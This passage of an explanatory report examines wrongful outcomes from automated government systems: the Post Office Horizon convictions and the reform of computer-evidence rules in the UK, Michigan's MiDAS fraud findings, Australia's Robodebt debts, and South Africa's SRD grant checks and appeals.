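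The Post Office settled for £57.75 million a few days before Fraser published his findings. Legal costs and the funder's return took about £46 million, or about £83,000 per claimant, which was more than the shortfall in Misra's branch. That left around £11.75 million, an average of £21,000 per claimant. One person suing alone would have needed much of the same expert work, so few could have afforded it. *Inside the Post Office compensation scandal* (Hyde, 2026) also describes how legal costs and funders reduced what claimants received. The government later set up a separate compensation scheme for the group.

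The Post Office used public money to defend Horizon. Lord Beamish put the amount at more than £100 million in a House of Lords debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026).

### Correcting the other convictions

The 2019 judgment did not overturn any convictions. People still had to appeal, and many were reluctant to return to court, had lost their papers or had died. By early 2024 courts had overturned only about a hundred convictions.

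In January 2024, a television drama about the case caused a public outcry. That May, Parliament passed the Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act 2024, which quashed the remaining qualifying convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland without requiring anyone to appeal. The Scottish Parliament passed its own law. Legislatures very rarely overturn convictions in bulk, and the Act probably cleared some people who had stolen money. Ministers accepted that risk because reviewing each case would have taken years, and in many cases the necessary evidence no longer existed.

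Hardly any other cases in this field reached the sixth step, correction of similar cases, as completely. But while the Act covered prosecutions by the Post Office and the Crown Prosecution Service, it excluded those by the Department for Work and Pensions, which runs the benefit system. Flinders (2026), in *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews*, counts about 100 of these prosecutions, made with the Post Office's support, and describes the department's review as slow.

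The Act also did not cover convictions based on Capture, the accounting program that some branches used before Horizon. Lord Beamish told the Lords in March 2026 that there were probably fewer than 30 of these cases. The convicted person in the first case to reach the Court of Appeal had already died, and the Post Office was opposing the appeal.

### What the public inquiry has found

The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry began in 2020 and gained the power to compel witnesses and documents in June 2021. Its chair, the retired judge Sir Wyn Williams, published the first volume of his final report in July 2025. The volume covers the harm to those affected and compensation.

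The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides* summarises Williams's main findings. About 1,000 people were wrongly prosecuted and convicted, slightly more than the Law Gazette's count. At least 59 people had contemplated suicide, and there was a "real possibility" that 13 had killed themselves because of what happened to them. Williams concluded that Post Office managers should have known the system was faulty while they were claiming it was accurate. He also criticised the Post Office and the government for being unnecessarily adversarial about compensation.

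The other five volumes will tell the story chronologically, from Horizon's creation onwards. On 8 July 2026, Sir Wyn Williams wrote that they were still some months from completion (Williams, 2026, *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams*). He had sent warning letters to the people and organisations he planned to criticise in the second and third volumes, who have a right to respond before publication. The inquiry had therefore not yet published its full account of who knew about the faults and why defendants did not learn of them.

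### Reform and the cost of proving every device reliable

Between January and April 2025, the government asked for views on the presumption. In February 2026 the justice minister Baroness Levitt accepted that it can create "an enormous obstacle for defendants", according to Parallel Parliament's *All 6 Debates between Baroness Levitt and Lord Sandhurst* (2026). She still opposed abolishing it.

Levitt gives her reasons in Parallel Parliament's *All 10 Parliamentary debates in the Lords on 10th Mar 2026* (2026). The prosecution relies on computer evidence in an estimated 90 percent of criminal cases, and most of it is uncontroversial, such as security camera footage or hospital notes. If the presumption were removed, defence lawyers could demand proof that each device had worked. Levitt, a former defence lawyer, said that good defence lawyers would do so whenever it helped their client. In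 a rape case that depended on social media messages, the police might need a statement from an American company that they have no power to compel. Some prosecutions could then collapse even though nobody had a real reason to doubt the messages.

Baroness Chakrabarti had tried to meet this objection. Her amendment, printed in full by Parallel Parliament, would have abolished the presumption but admitted computer evidence if any one of three conditions held:

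- nobody challenged it;
- the court thought that nobody could reasonably challenge it;
- the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable.

The first two conditions would have admitted most routine evidence, so Levitt's warning about every case applies more to simple abolition than to this proposal. The foreign social media company would still be a problem whenever a defendant had a plausible challenge. Lord Arbuthnot, a longtime campaigner for subpostmasters, said that France, Germany and India have stricter rules and that their criminal courts still function. Levitt replied that the international comparisons needed more work.

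Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment after Levitt promised a different reform that would keep the presumption. The government would ask the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, which writes the rules for criminal courts, to require extra safeguards and "enhanced disclosure" when computer-generated evidence could decide an issue in a case. Rules are quicker to make and easier to correct than an Act of Parliament. The committee's *1 May 2026 agenda* (2026) included an item on hearsay and direct evidence from the same computer, which is a narrower subject than the reform Levitt described.

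Extra disclosure would address the problem in Misra's case more directly than a new burden of proof, and it need not be expensive. A court could require the known error log for the months in question without asking anyone to prove that the whole system worked. The log would help a defendant like Misra only if she received it before she had to raise an issue with the computer evidence. Levitt said that the prosecution would have to prove a computer's accuracy once a defendant raised "a real issue", but Baroness Kidron had asked how anyone could raise one without proper access to the system. The new rules would also leave out civil cases like Castleton's, although Levitt agreed to discuss those.

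The government has not proposed a separate test for evidence generated by AI. The Ministry of Justice's 2025 consultation grouped it with accounting programs like Horizon and with automated fraud detection, and suggested leaving out of that category material that a device merely records, such as photographs, video and text messages. Deepfakes are hard to classify this way because software generates them, but the party relying on one would present it as an ordinary recording. The campaign group JUSTICE cited both AI and deepfakes in its briefing *Victims and Courts Bill* (2026), which supported stricter admissibility rules.

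A presumption that the computer was "operating correctly" is also a poor fit for AI systems that estimate probabilities, which the research project PROBabLE Futures (2025) studies across the criminal justice system. A program that flags suspicious accounts could work exactly as its designers intended and still be wrong about one in 20 of the people it flags. An error log might show nothing unusual, because the software has not malfunctioned. The defendant would need to know how often the program is wrong about people in similar circumstances, which someone would have to have tested before the trial.

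## Automated benefit debts in Michigan and Australia

The Post Office had to go to court to convict a subpostmaster, but a benefit agency can often declare a debt itself and collect it from a person's wages or tax refund, leaving the person to object afterwards. Michigan's unemployment agency did this with software called MiDAS, which it used to accuse tens of thousands of people of fraud between 2013 and 2015. Australia's federal government did it on a larger scale from 2015 to 2019, in a scheme that became known as Robodebt.

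Both systems compared databases and applied fixed rules, without using generative AI. They also estimated some people's income by averaging it over time, which gives false results for anyone who worked for only part of the period.

### How MiDAS turned a mismatch into a fraud finding

The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) cost $47 million and began operating in October 2013. When the agency adopted MiDAS, it laid off a third of its staff, including nearly the whole fraud investigation unit, according to Gilman (2026) in *Code and Consequences*.

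Much of what outsiders know about the software comes from a lawsuit by five claimants. In the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, Judge David Lawson called it "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence." It followed "logic trees", sets of fixed rules that the agency had written:

1. MiDAS compared a claimant's records with information from employers and flagged any discrepancy.
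2. It sent the claimant a questionnaire, on paper or through an online account.
3. If the claimant did not reply within 14 days on paper or 10 days online, it recorded a finding of intentional fraud.
4. It issued notices of the finding and a demand for the overpaid benefits plus a penalty.
5. If the claimant did not appeal within 30 days, it demanded payment and then intercepted tax refunds. The agency took the rest from the person's wages.

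Staff could perform every step except creating the questionnaire, so two companies that had worked on MiDAS argued that people, not software, had decided most of the five cases. Lawson replied that they had missed the point, because the logic trees required a fraud finding no matter who applied them.

A mismatch can have an innocent explanation. An employer may report that a worker quit when the worker believes they were laid off, or a payroll office may enter the wrong week. The claimants alleged that MiDAS did not distinguish such cases from fraud and searched records going back six years. Clay (2019), writing for the federal appeals court in *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc*, set out these allegations, which the court had to assume were true at that stage.

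The agency also created mismatches through "income spreading," dividing a person's quarterly earnings equally among the weeks of the quarter. Anyone who had truthfully reported no income for some of those weeks then appeared to have lied.

In Khadija Cole's case, the agency found that she had earned exactly $733.45 in every week from early April to late June 2014. Thirteen such weeks come to about $9,535, so it had probably divided a quarterly total by 13. It then calculated that she had received $362 too much each week:

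- overpayment: 13 × $362 = $4,706;
- penalty: 4 × $4,706 = $18,824.

Cole later admitted fraud in a settlement with the agency during her bankruptcy, so her case does not show that the accusation was false. But few people earn the same amount to the cent for 13 weeks, and an official who looked at those earnings might have asked her employer for the actual figures. The consulting firm CSG had recommended spreading income only when the employer had not replied and the claimant had given no credible figures.

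### Silence as proof of intent

Fraud requires intent, and MiDAS could not assess it. The questionnaire asked claimants whether they had intentionally given false information, then why they had believed they were entitled to benefits. The choices included "I needed the money" and "I did not understand how to report my earnings or separation reason". Some answers to the second question produced a fraud finding even if the person had answered no to the first.

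The form also left out what the agency suspected and what would happen if the person did not reply. CSG had advised the agency to include both, along with the possible penalty, and to have an examiner review the software's recommendations, but the agency did neither. But CSG also proposed removing answers that led to findings of innocent error, and it wanted to change a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud because they thought it too harsh on claimants.

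In an ordinary default judgment, a person who does not respond loses a claim for money. Michigan's agency also recorded that the person had intended to deceive it. This finding added a penalty of twice the overpayment for amounts under $500 and four times the overpayment for amounts of $500 or more. Patti Jo Cahoo, the lead plaintiff, faced a penalty of $28,380 on an alleged overpayment of $7,095.

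Many people had little reason to look for a questionnaire, because they had stopped claiming benefits months or years earlier. The five plaintiffs gave different explanations for missing theirs.

| Claimant | Where the agency sent its notices | What went wrong | How the claimant reports finding out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cahoo | Online account, with email alerts | Was no longer claiming, and deleted some alerts | Credit report, when considering bankruptcy |
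| Mendyk | Postal address | Had moved | New benefit claim in 2017 |
| Cole | Online account, with email alerts | Says she received no email | Statement of debt by post in 2016 |
| Davison | Postal address | Had moved | Loss of her tax refund |
| Pak | Postal address, later an online account | Answered the first forms but took later ones for duplicates | Loss of his tax refund |

The evidence contradicts parts of these accounts. Kristen Mendyk listed the debt in her bankruptcy papers in December 2016, before the date she says she learned of it. The agency sent some emails about the questionnaires, although the original complaint alleged that it sent none. The claimants had also agreed to keep their addresses up to date or check their online accounts.

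Still, the agency ignored clear signs that its notices were not arriving. The post office returned several letters addressed to Mendyk as undeliverable while the agency was collecting $5,983.71 from her wages and tax refunds. Michelle Davison gave the agency her new address by telephone in December 2014. The agency did not resend the questionnaire, but less than three weeks later it sent a fraud finding to the new address.

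People who did find out had trouble getting an explanation. Gilman reports that the agency failed to answer more than 90 percent of calls to its helpline. The notices gave the agency's reasons for thinking it had overpaid someone, but not its reasons for thinking the person had lied. They also omitted that the agency could accept a late appeal for a good reason, which people who had missed the deadline needed to know.

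### What the agency found when it reviewed the cases

The most quoted figure about MiDAS, that 93 percent of its fraud findings were wrong, comes from a review the agency carried out with the U.S. Department of Labor in 2016. According to Michigan Building Trades (2017), the agency re-examined 22,427 cases and found no fraud in 20,965 of them. Judge Clay's opinion credits the review to the state's Auditor General, but FOX 17 (2016) attributes both the review and the percentage to the agency.

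The 22,427 cases were less than half of the 53,633 the system flagged as fraud between late 2013 and mid-2015, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). Sander Levin, a member of Congress from Michigan, pressed for a review of the others. In January 2017 the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency extended its review to cases in which staff had taken some part, as it announced in *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017).

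The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the final results, which cover every fraud penalty from October 2013 to August 2015 that nobody had appealed.

| Who made the original finding | Cases | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer first, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
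| Total | 62,784 | about 70% |

The best figure for the share of fully automated findings that were reversed is 85 percent. If the first 22,427 cases are all in the top row, the agency reversed roughly three-quarters of the remaining automated findings, compared with 93 percent of the first batch. The agency did not explain the difference.

Cases with an investigator were reversed much less often, but their 44 percent reversal rate is still very high for accusations of fraud. The two groups may have differed in other ways, so the figures do not measure how many errors the investigators prevented. The agency's records do not always show who made a decision. One of its witnesses testified that an examiner had decided Mendyk's case, but the file shows that the software moved the case through its final stages within seconds, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m.

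The agency said that in most of the reversed cases, people had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. They could still have to repay the benefits, but without a penalty of up to four times the amount. In other cases, the employer had reported wages for a quarter, but the person had not earned them in the weeks they claimed benefits, which is the error that income spreading produces.

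The agency refunded $20.8 million after the reviews. The state had also criminally charged some of the people it accused, and in July 2017 it dropped the charges against 186 of them, WKAR (2017) reports.

### How few people appealed

The review also measured errors in decisions that nobody challenged, a measurement most cases in this field lack. Claimants had resolved another 4,955 fraud cases from the same period through appeals, which, with the 62,784 unappealed cases, gives an appeal rate of about 7 percent.

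Poor notice is a more likely explanation for the low appeal rate than small stakes or correct findings, although fear, confusion and the unanswered telephones probably contributed. Shavell's model predicts more appeals when people have more to lose, and these people faced a fourfold penalty. Most of the findings against people who did not appeal were wrong, since the agency reversed about 70 percent of them.

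Those who appealed usually won. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports that the state auditor found judges had upheld the fraud finding in only 8 percent of appeals. This rate can't be compared directly with the review's results, because the agency could lose a hearing by failing to bring evidence. But in this case the high overturn rate was a fairly good warning of errors in the unchallenged decisions.

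Gilman writes that the agency's losses were numerous enough by 2014 to alert it to the problem. One judge described the agency's evidence in a case as "laughable", and agency managers complained about critical judges to a senior official in the state's hearing system. The backlog of appeals grew to more than 26,000 cases of all kinds in April 2015, according to FOX 17 (2016). The station quoted someone who had seen claimants take time off work for hearings and learn on arrival that their cases had been dismissed.

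Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who directed the agency's policy unit, testified that he had advised against the fraud logic trees and that nobody had acted on his advice. His testimony appears in the second *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC* ruling, in which the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan considered whether the case should go to trial. The agency's director, Sharon Moffet-Massey, switched off automated fraud findings in August 2015 after staff told her that the system was finding fraud too often. A month later, she was still telling the Department of Labor that she could find no federal rule against them. In November, the department formally concluded that the automated fraud findings broke federal regulations.

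### Ten years of lawsuits in Michigan

In early 2017, the state settled the first major lawsuit, *Zynda v. Arwood*, agreeing to suspend collections based on automated findings and review the cases. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017) describes the agreement as putting into writing changes the agency had already made. Michigan later passed a law that bars fraud findings based solely on a mismatch identified by a computer.

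Grant Bauserman sued for compensation. In December 2014 the agency had told him he owed $19,910. He appealed on time through its website, but the hearing office sent his case back to the agency, which took his tax refund in June 2015 before resolving the dispute. In September the agency concluded that he had been entitled to his benefits, and it later returned the money. Bauserman needed the agency to stop collecting until somebody had decided his appeal. Better notice would not have protected him, because he had received notice, recognised the error and filed a proper appeal.

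The agency sent its notices to his fellow plaintiff, Teddy Broe, through an online account Broe had stopped using. It rejected his appeal as late but eventually decided in his favour.

The state argued that the two plaintiffs could not claim damages for a breach of Michigan's constitution. The Michigan Supreme Court rejected this argument by four votes to three in *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022). People can now sue the state for damages when it violates their constitutional rights, unless the constitution leaves enforcement to another branch of government or another adequate remedy exists. Two of the three dissenters thought only the legislature should create such a claim. The third, Justice Clement, would have kept an older test that let courts award damages in some cases, but she thought this case did not meet it.

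In January 2024 a court approved a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people, according to Carr (2024) in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*. The approval came more than eight years after Bauserman sued, and the settlement averages nearly $6,700 per person before any deductions.

Cahoo and her fellow plaintiffs did less well in federal court. In 2019 the appeals court let them sue agency officials because they alleged that the agency had cut off benefits without any warning or hearing. In 2023 it ended the case against the last two officials. According to FindLaw's *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*, the evidence by then showed that the four remaining plaintiffs had already stopped receiving benefits when the agency accused them. The agency had sent them questionnaires and notices, and they had a right to appeal before it took their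 money. The court decided that no earlier case had made it clear to the officials that this process was inadequate.

The court did not decide whether the notices were constitutional, but it gave considerable weight to the agency having sent them, even though correcting an error depends on someone reading them. The lower court had also refused to let the plaintiffs represent everyone affected. That left four individual claims and extensive argument about who had opened which emails. Two of the companies that had worked on the system settled for a total of $180,000.

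Another class action, *Saunders*, concerns people who had to repay money before their appeals were decided. Gilman reports a $55 million settlement that was awaiting final approval in April 2025. She also describes continuing litigation over whether the state has kept its promises in *Zynda*.

### How averaging created debts in Australia

Australia's Department of Human Services, which ran the benefits agency Centrelink, developed Robodebt to recover overpayments going back to the 2010–11 financial year. The scheme compared the earnings people had reported to Centrelink with annual income figures from the tax office.

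Australian benefits depend on what a person earns in each fortnight, which the tax office figures did not show. The department estimated it by dividing the annual figure equally among the fortnights. This method works for someone with steady pay but not for someone who worked for part of the year and claimed benefits for the rest, as many people on unemployment and student payments do.

Suppose a woman earns A$13,000 between July and December, then loses her job and claims benefits from January to June. While on benefits, she correctly reports that she is earning nothing.

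| | July–December (13 fortnights) | January–June (13 fortnights) |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings per fortnight | A$1,000 | A$0 |
| Averaged earnings per fortnight | A$500 | A$500 |
| Benefits | None | Full payment |

The average is A$13,000 ÷ 26 = A$500. The calculation therefore shows A$6,500 of undeclared income while she was on benefits, although her annual total is correct. Under a simplified rule, the first A$100 of earnings has no effect and each further dollar reduces the payment by 50 cents. She therefore appears to have been overpaid by (A$500 − A$100) × 0.5 = A$200 each fortnight, which adds up to a debt of A$2,600 over 13 fortnights, even though she owes nothing.

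Averaging also lowers her apparent income from July to December, but she was not claiming benefits then, so the errors do not cancel out.

### Who had to prove the debt

Before Robodebt, Centrelink staff could ask an employer for payroll records when the tax data did not match a person's reports. Under Robodebt, Centrelink avoided most of that work by asking the recipient instead. A letter directed the person to a website to confirm or correct the income information. To show what they had earned each fortnight, recipients might need bank statements or payslips from five years earlier, and the employer might have closed since then.

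The department could use the average if a person did not respond or if they confirmed the annual total, which was usually correct. Someone with no reason to expect averaging could therefore agree with every figure on the screen and still end up with a debt. Many people in Michigan did not know there was a question to answer, whereas many in Australia knew but did not realise how much depended on their reply.

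The Australian government was legally required to show that someone owed it money, but in practice recipients had to disprove debts it had only estimated. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* describes recipients who could not respond because of disability, disadvantage or distress. Centrelink was supposed to exclude some vulnerable people or give them extra help, but the markers identifying them in its files often lapsed. Centrelink also passed some debts to private collectors.

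### Why losing at the tribunal changed nothing

Some recipients challenged their debts and won. They could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent body that re-examined government decisions. Benefit cases began at its first level, where hearings were private and the tribunal did not normally publish its decisions. The losing side could appeal to a second level, which published its decisions.

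In 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, ruled in several cases that averaged income was not enough to prove a debt. His reasoning also applied to other people whose debts were calculated by averaging. The department did not appeal. The Royal Commission later found that the department "felt free to reject the reasoning in those decisions" and kept using averaging, according to the Canberra Times.

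A first-level ruling settled only that one case. The winner had no reason to appeal, so only the government could take the question to a level where the ruling would be public. If it had lost there, lawyers and journalists could have told thousands of other recipients about the ruling. By accepting each defeat, the government gave up only the debt in that case and could keep collecting the others. Galanter had described this tactic more than 40 years earlier, writing that repeat players settle the cases they expect to lose.

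Whether or not the silence was deliberate, the Commission found that it had protected the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, from bad publicity about what the decisions meant and how many there were. In *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*, Bill Shorten, the minister who inherited the problem, dated the first critical rulings to 2016. He accused the previous government of having "effectively neutered" the tribunal. Shorten was attacking political opponents, but the Commission's findings support the point that the rulings had little effect on other cases.

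### The test cases of 2019

Lawyers at Victoria Legal Aid, a publicly funded service, took the question to the Federal Court, where the government could not keep a ruling private. Their first client was Madeleine Masterton, a nurse with an alleged debt of about A$4,000. She sued in February 2019. The government then recalculated her debt as zero and argued that the court had nothing left to decide.

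That could have ended the challenge, but legal aid lawyers had other clients with the same problem, and in June they brought a second case for Deanna Amato. The government had claimed A$2,754 from her and taken her tax refund. When it later recalculated the debt using her actual fortnightly earnings, she owed A$1.48. Because the government had already taken her money, cancelling the debt could not resolve the whole case.

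In November 2019 the government announced that it would stop raising debts solely from averaged income. On 27 November the Federal Court declared, with the government's consent, that the demand for Amato's money had been invalid because the averaged figures could not support a conclusion that she owed the debt. The court never held a contested trial on the scheme, but its declaration was public, and the government could not privately set aside the court's view of the law.

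Carney had reached much the same conclusion more than two years earlier. The legal aid lawyers brought the issue to a public forum and continued with a second client after the government conceded to the first.

### What the Royal Commission found

A new government set up a Royal Commission, a public inquiry with power to compel evidence, in August 2022. Its chair, the former judge Catherine Holmes, reported in July 2023. She called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", a passage Prime Minister Albanese quoted in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. The scheme did not follow the law on calculating income or produce accurate results, according to a summary of the report (Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, 2023).

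Officials had known about the legal problem before the scheme began. LSJ, the magazine of the Law Society of New South Wales, reports that the Department of Social Services repeatedly warned in January and February 2015 that averaging might require a change in the law. The minister, Scott Morrison, signed a document mentioning that possibility on 20 February. The proposal later sent to Cabinet did not disclose the plan to use averaging, and the Commission found the proposal misleading.

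Holmes had expected to learn how such an unreliable method became government policy. In the preface, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), she wrote that she was startled by the many other ways the scheme had failed the public. The Commission also criticised two of the bodies meant to supervise government, the Commonwealth Ombudsman and the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner, according to barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023). According to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), public criticism had been heavy since the end of 2016, so the scheme continued for nearly three years after its problems became widely known.

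The report made 57 recommendations. According to The Standard, they included a body to monitor automated decisions, and a sealed chapter referred some people for possible civil or criminal action.

### Repayment and compensation

The government had raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business. It had collected more than A$750 million from 381,000 of them, The New Daily (2023) reports, or about A$2,000 each.

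In 2020 the government agreed to a settlement that news reports valued at A$1.2 billion. Most of that was refunds and cancelled debts. Only A$112 million was compensation, less than A$300 for each person who had paid, before legal costs were deducted. SBS reports that the Commission later advised against a new compensation scheme because it would be too complex, and preferred raising benefits. One welfare group replied that higher payments were no substitute for compensating the victims.

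The victims' lawyers returned to court with evidence the Commission had uncovered. In September 2025, nearly six years after conceding that the debts were invalid, the government agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation, subject to the Federal Court's approval. That was more than four times the original amount.

### What Australia changed

The reforms address unpublished tribunal decisions more directly than automation. In October 2024 a new Administrative Review Tribunal replaced the one that had heard the Robodebt appeals. The new tribunal must publish decisions that involve a significant conclusion of law or have significant implications for government policy. A ruling like Carney's should therefore become public even if the department does not appeal. However, the tribunal must first recognise that a decision is significant. A department can also still decline to apply a ruling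 to other people, though it would now have to do so openly.

The Commission wanted the government to tell people when it used automation to make decisions, give them a clear way to challenge the results, and let independent experts examine the rules and algorithms. The government accepted the case for a general legal framework for automated decisions and began consulting on one in November 2024.

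Parliament enacted a narrower requirement the following month in the Privacy and Other Legislation Amendment Act 2024. From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by the Privacy Act, including federal agencies and many companies, must describe in their privacy policies the kinds of significant decisions that computer programs make or substantially help to make.

A Robodebt recipient might have learned from such a policy that Centrelink used automation, but only if she had looked for the policy. A general statement would not have told her that Centrelink had averaged her income. To check her debt, she needed the formula and the figures in her own case.

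### Why the two failures needed different remedies

Few claimants in Michigan appealed, and many more would have benefited from doing so. If another 10,000 had known about the fraud findings, appealed and won at the rate the auditor reported, judges would have cleared about 9,200 of them. The state could have made appeals more common by checking addresses, treating returned mail as a failed notice and explaining how to file a late appeal. It could have made many appeals unnecessary by not treating a failure to respond as fraud.

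In Australia, the tribunal had already found the error in the formula, but no rule required the department to publish the result, appeal against it or apply it to everyone in the same position. Another 10,000 successful appeals would have cancelled 10,000 debts and left the formula in use, unless the number of appeals had become embarrassing enough to prompt a change.

The faults also led the two governments to correct their cases differently. Michigan's agency had to reconsider each case because some claimants had committed fraud, and the review lasted into 2017. Australia could withdraw debts based on averaging without working out what each person owed, because the method could not prove that anyone owed them. That was quicker, but it probably meant refunding some people who had been overpaid.

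## South Africa's automated checks for a social grant

South Africa's Social Relief of Distress (SRD) grant is a small monthly payment for adults with little or no income. Automated checks of bank accounts and government records decide who gets it. People refused the grant lodge about a million appeals a month and lose 99 percent of them, according to figures that a lawyer challenging the system gave in court, reported by Roberts (2026) in *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal*. The rules stop people from giving the appeal tribunal new evidence that the checks were wrong. In Michigan, by contrast, only about 7 percent of the people accused of fraud appealed, and most of those who did won.

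### From emergency payment to monthly means test

The government introduced the grant in May 2020 for adults under 60 who had lost work in the pandemic. It paid R350 a month and now pays R370, about US$23. Around 8 million people receive it. To qualify, a person must have no more than R624 a month in "income" or "financial support".

The South African Social Security Agency (SASSA) accepts applications only online. Applicants declare that they have too little to live on and answer questions about their money. SASSA then runs two automated checks, and repeats them every month:

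- **Database check.** SASSA looks for the applicant in the records of other public bodies, including the Home Affairs department, the tax service, the Unemployment Insurance Fund and the student aid scheme.
- **Bank check.** SASSA finds out from the applicant's bank how much money came into the account that month. If the total is above R624, it refuses the grant.

Both checks compare records and apply fixed rules, without generative AI. SASSA separately uses facial recognition to confirm some applicants' identities.

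In April 2022, the minister cut the income limit from R595 to R350, required people to apply online and gave the bank check priority whenever the two checks disagreed. Approvals fell from 10.9 million in March to 5.6 million in April. In *Governments shouldn't rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (Wits University, 2026), the legal scholar Mark Gaffley attributes this drop to the new digital process. But applications fell just as steeply, from 15.8 million to 8.1 million, and SASSA approved 69 percent of them in both months. Approvals therefore fell because fewer people applied. The online-only rule may have discouraged people from applying, but so may the lower income limit, which the government raised to R624 later that year after another court challenge.

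### When money for someone else counts as income

SASSA refused the grant to one person who had received money from a sister to buy medicine for their mother. Suppose a woman with no earnings receives R700 one month for the same purpose and spends all of it at the pharmacy. The bank check counts the R700 as her income, which puts her R76 over the limit, so she loses her R370 grant. The bank's record of the deposit is accurate, but the check wrongly treats the money as hers to live on.

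The check can also count the same money twice. If a man earns R1,000 and passes R700 of it to his wife, each account receives more than R624, although the couple has only R500 per person.

Irregular work causes another problem, because someone who earns R900 in one month and nothing in the next two fails the check for the first month despite averaging R300 a month. The check can go wrong by looking at too short a period, the opposite of Robodebt's error of spreading income over too long a one.

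### An appeal without new evidence

An applicant has 90 days to appeal, again only online. An independent tribunal, whose members the minister appoints, decides the appeal. Regulation 6(c) bars the applicant from submitting "any evidence or information" that SASSA did not have at the time of the application. The application form has no place for a pharmacy receipt or an explanation from a relative, so applicants cannot submit such evidence when they apply either.

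Judge Leonard Twala of the High Court in Pretoria set out these rules in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (Twala, 2025). The government conceded in that case that the appeal did not allow further evidence and was too narrow.

The judgment gives less detail about how the tribunal handles an appeal. Herman van Eeden, the lawyer for SASSA and the social development department, later told the appeal court that the tribunal verifies the information from the databases to see whether the person qualified. The claimants' side says the tribunal simply reruns the same automated bank and database checks. On either account, the tribunal consults the kind of data that led to the refusal.

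A second check of the woman's account will show the same R700 deposit. More accurate bank data would not help, because no bank record shows why her sister sent the money. The woman knows about the refusal, has good reason to think it is wrong, could prove it with a receipt and can file an appeal. Her case fails at the fifth of the six steps, which requires a hearing able to find the error.

An applicant may also be refused because a government record is out of date. For example, the unemployment fund might still list a man whose payments ended 18 months ago. Van Eeden said that people like him learn the reason for the refusal, can have the record corrected and can then rely on the tribunal to check again. That could work if the fund updates its records before the tribunal checks them. But the man depends on the fund to do this, and he cannot simply send the tribunal proof that his payments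 stopped. Twala called it "absurd" to make applicants responsible for keeping the government's own databases up to date.

The results of past appeals fit this explanation. Between July and October 2022, no more than 0.83 percent of appeals succeeded in any month, according to the Institute for Economic Justice's *SRD court case synopsis* (2023). Every appeal against a finding that the applicant had too much money failed, and there were at least 1.2 million of these appeals each month. Many of those applicants may really have been over the limit, but it is hard to believe that SASSA was right about all of them, so the tribunal probably could not see the mistakes.

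If the tribunal repeats a check on unchanged data, it will usually agree with the first result, whether that result was right or wrong. A 99 percent refusal rate therefore does not show that SASSA's decisions are correct.

Shavell's model predicts that few people would make such an appeal. At a 1 percent chance of success, an appeal over one month's grant is worth R3.70 on average, which might not cover the cost of the phone data. Yet in a survey of people who had missed out on the grant, 84 percent of those who had applied said they had appealed at least once, and only 5.3 percent had ever won. They may have overestimated their chances, or needed the money badly enough to try anyway. Others gave up. "The appeal doesn't change anything," one told the researchers. An applicant named Mtshali compared dealing with the automated system to "shouting into an empty room and only hearing your echo,"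 according to Context, the Thomson Reuters Foundation's news site.

### How many refusals are wrong

Nobody has re-examined a random sample of SASSA's decisions, so the share of wrong refusals is uncertain. The most quoted figure comes from the Southern Africa Labour and Development Research Unit, which estimated in October 2021 that the system was wrongly rejecting 35 percent of eligible people, or 4.5 million out of 13 million. The unit based its estimate on the age of the unemployment data, which officials had said was one to two years old, and the rate at which South Africans move in and out of work.

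That is a reasonable estimate of the effect of stale data, but not a count of actual errors. It also predates April 2022. Until then, applicants had to be unemployed, and the rules did not make the bank check decisive. The challengers' lawyer, Jason Brickhill, was still citing a similar figure, 33 percent, in August 2026.

*Systemic exclusion from a South African social assistance transfer* (Howson, Baduza and colleagues at the Institute for Economic Justice, 2025) surveyed 900 people living below South Africa's upper poverty line who had gone without the grant in at least one month from December 2023 to February 2024. The researchers asked each person about their circumstances and compared the answers with the reasons the South African Social Security Agency (SASSA) gave for refusing applications.

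| SASSA's reason | Share of refusals | Researchers' own assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Another source of income | 71.0% | 24.1% had enough money to be ineligible |
| Failed identity check | 10.6% | 2.5% had no valid ID |
| Registered with the unemployment fund | 6.0% | 3.3% received more than R624 from it |
| Registered for student aid | 4.2% | None received student aid |

The survey also asked people who had failed the bank check what the money was. Of 230 answers, 51 described money held for somebody else, and 109 described one-off help, much of it possibly from within the household. Only 31 described pay for work. One respondent's mother sewed clothes for church members and sometimes used the respondent's account to collect the payments.

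Howson and colleagues judged that SASSA had wrongly excluded 71.7 percent of the people surveyed. The survey deliberately looked for people who had missed out, so this is not an error rate for all applicants. The respondents reported their own income, and the institute was suing the government over these rules when it did the research. Its assessment also leaves out loans and money held for others, which the government thought should count. Even so, the answers show that wrongly counted deposits were common in this group. The 2021 estimate did not address this kind of error.

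### Two organisations take the rules to court

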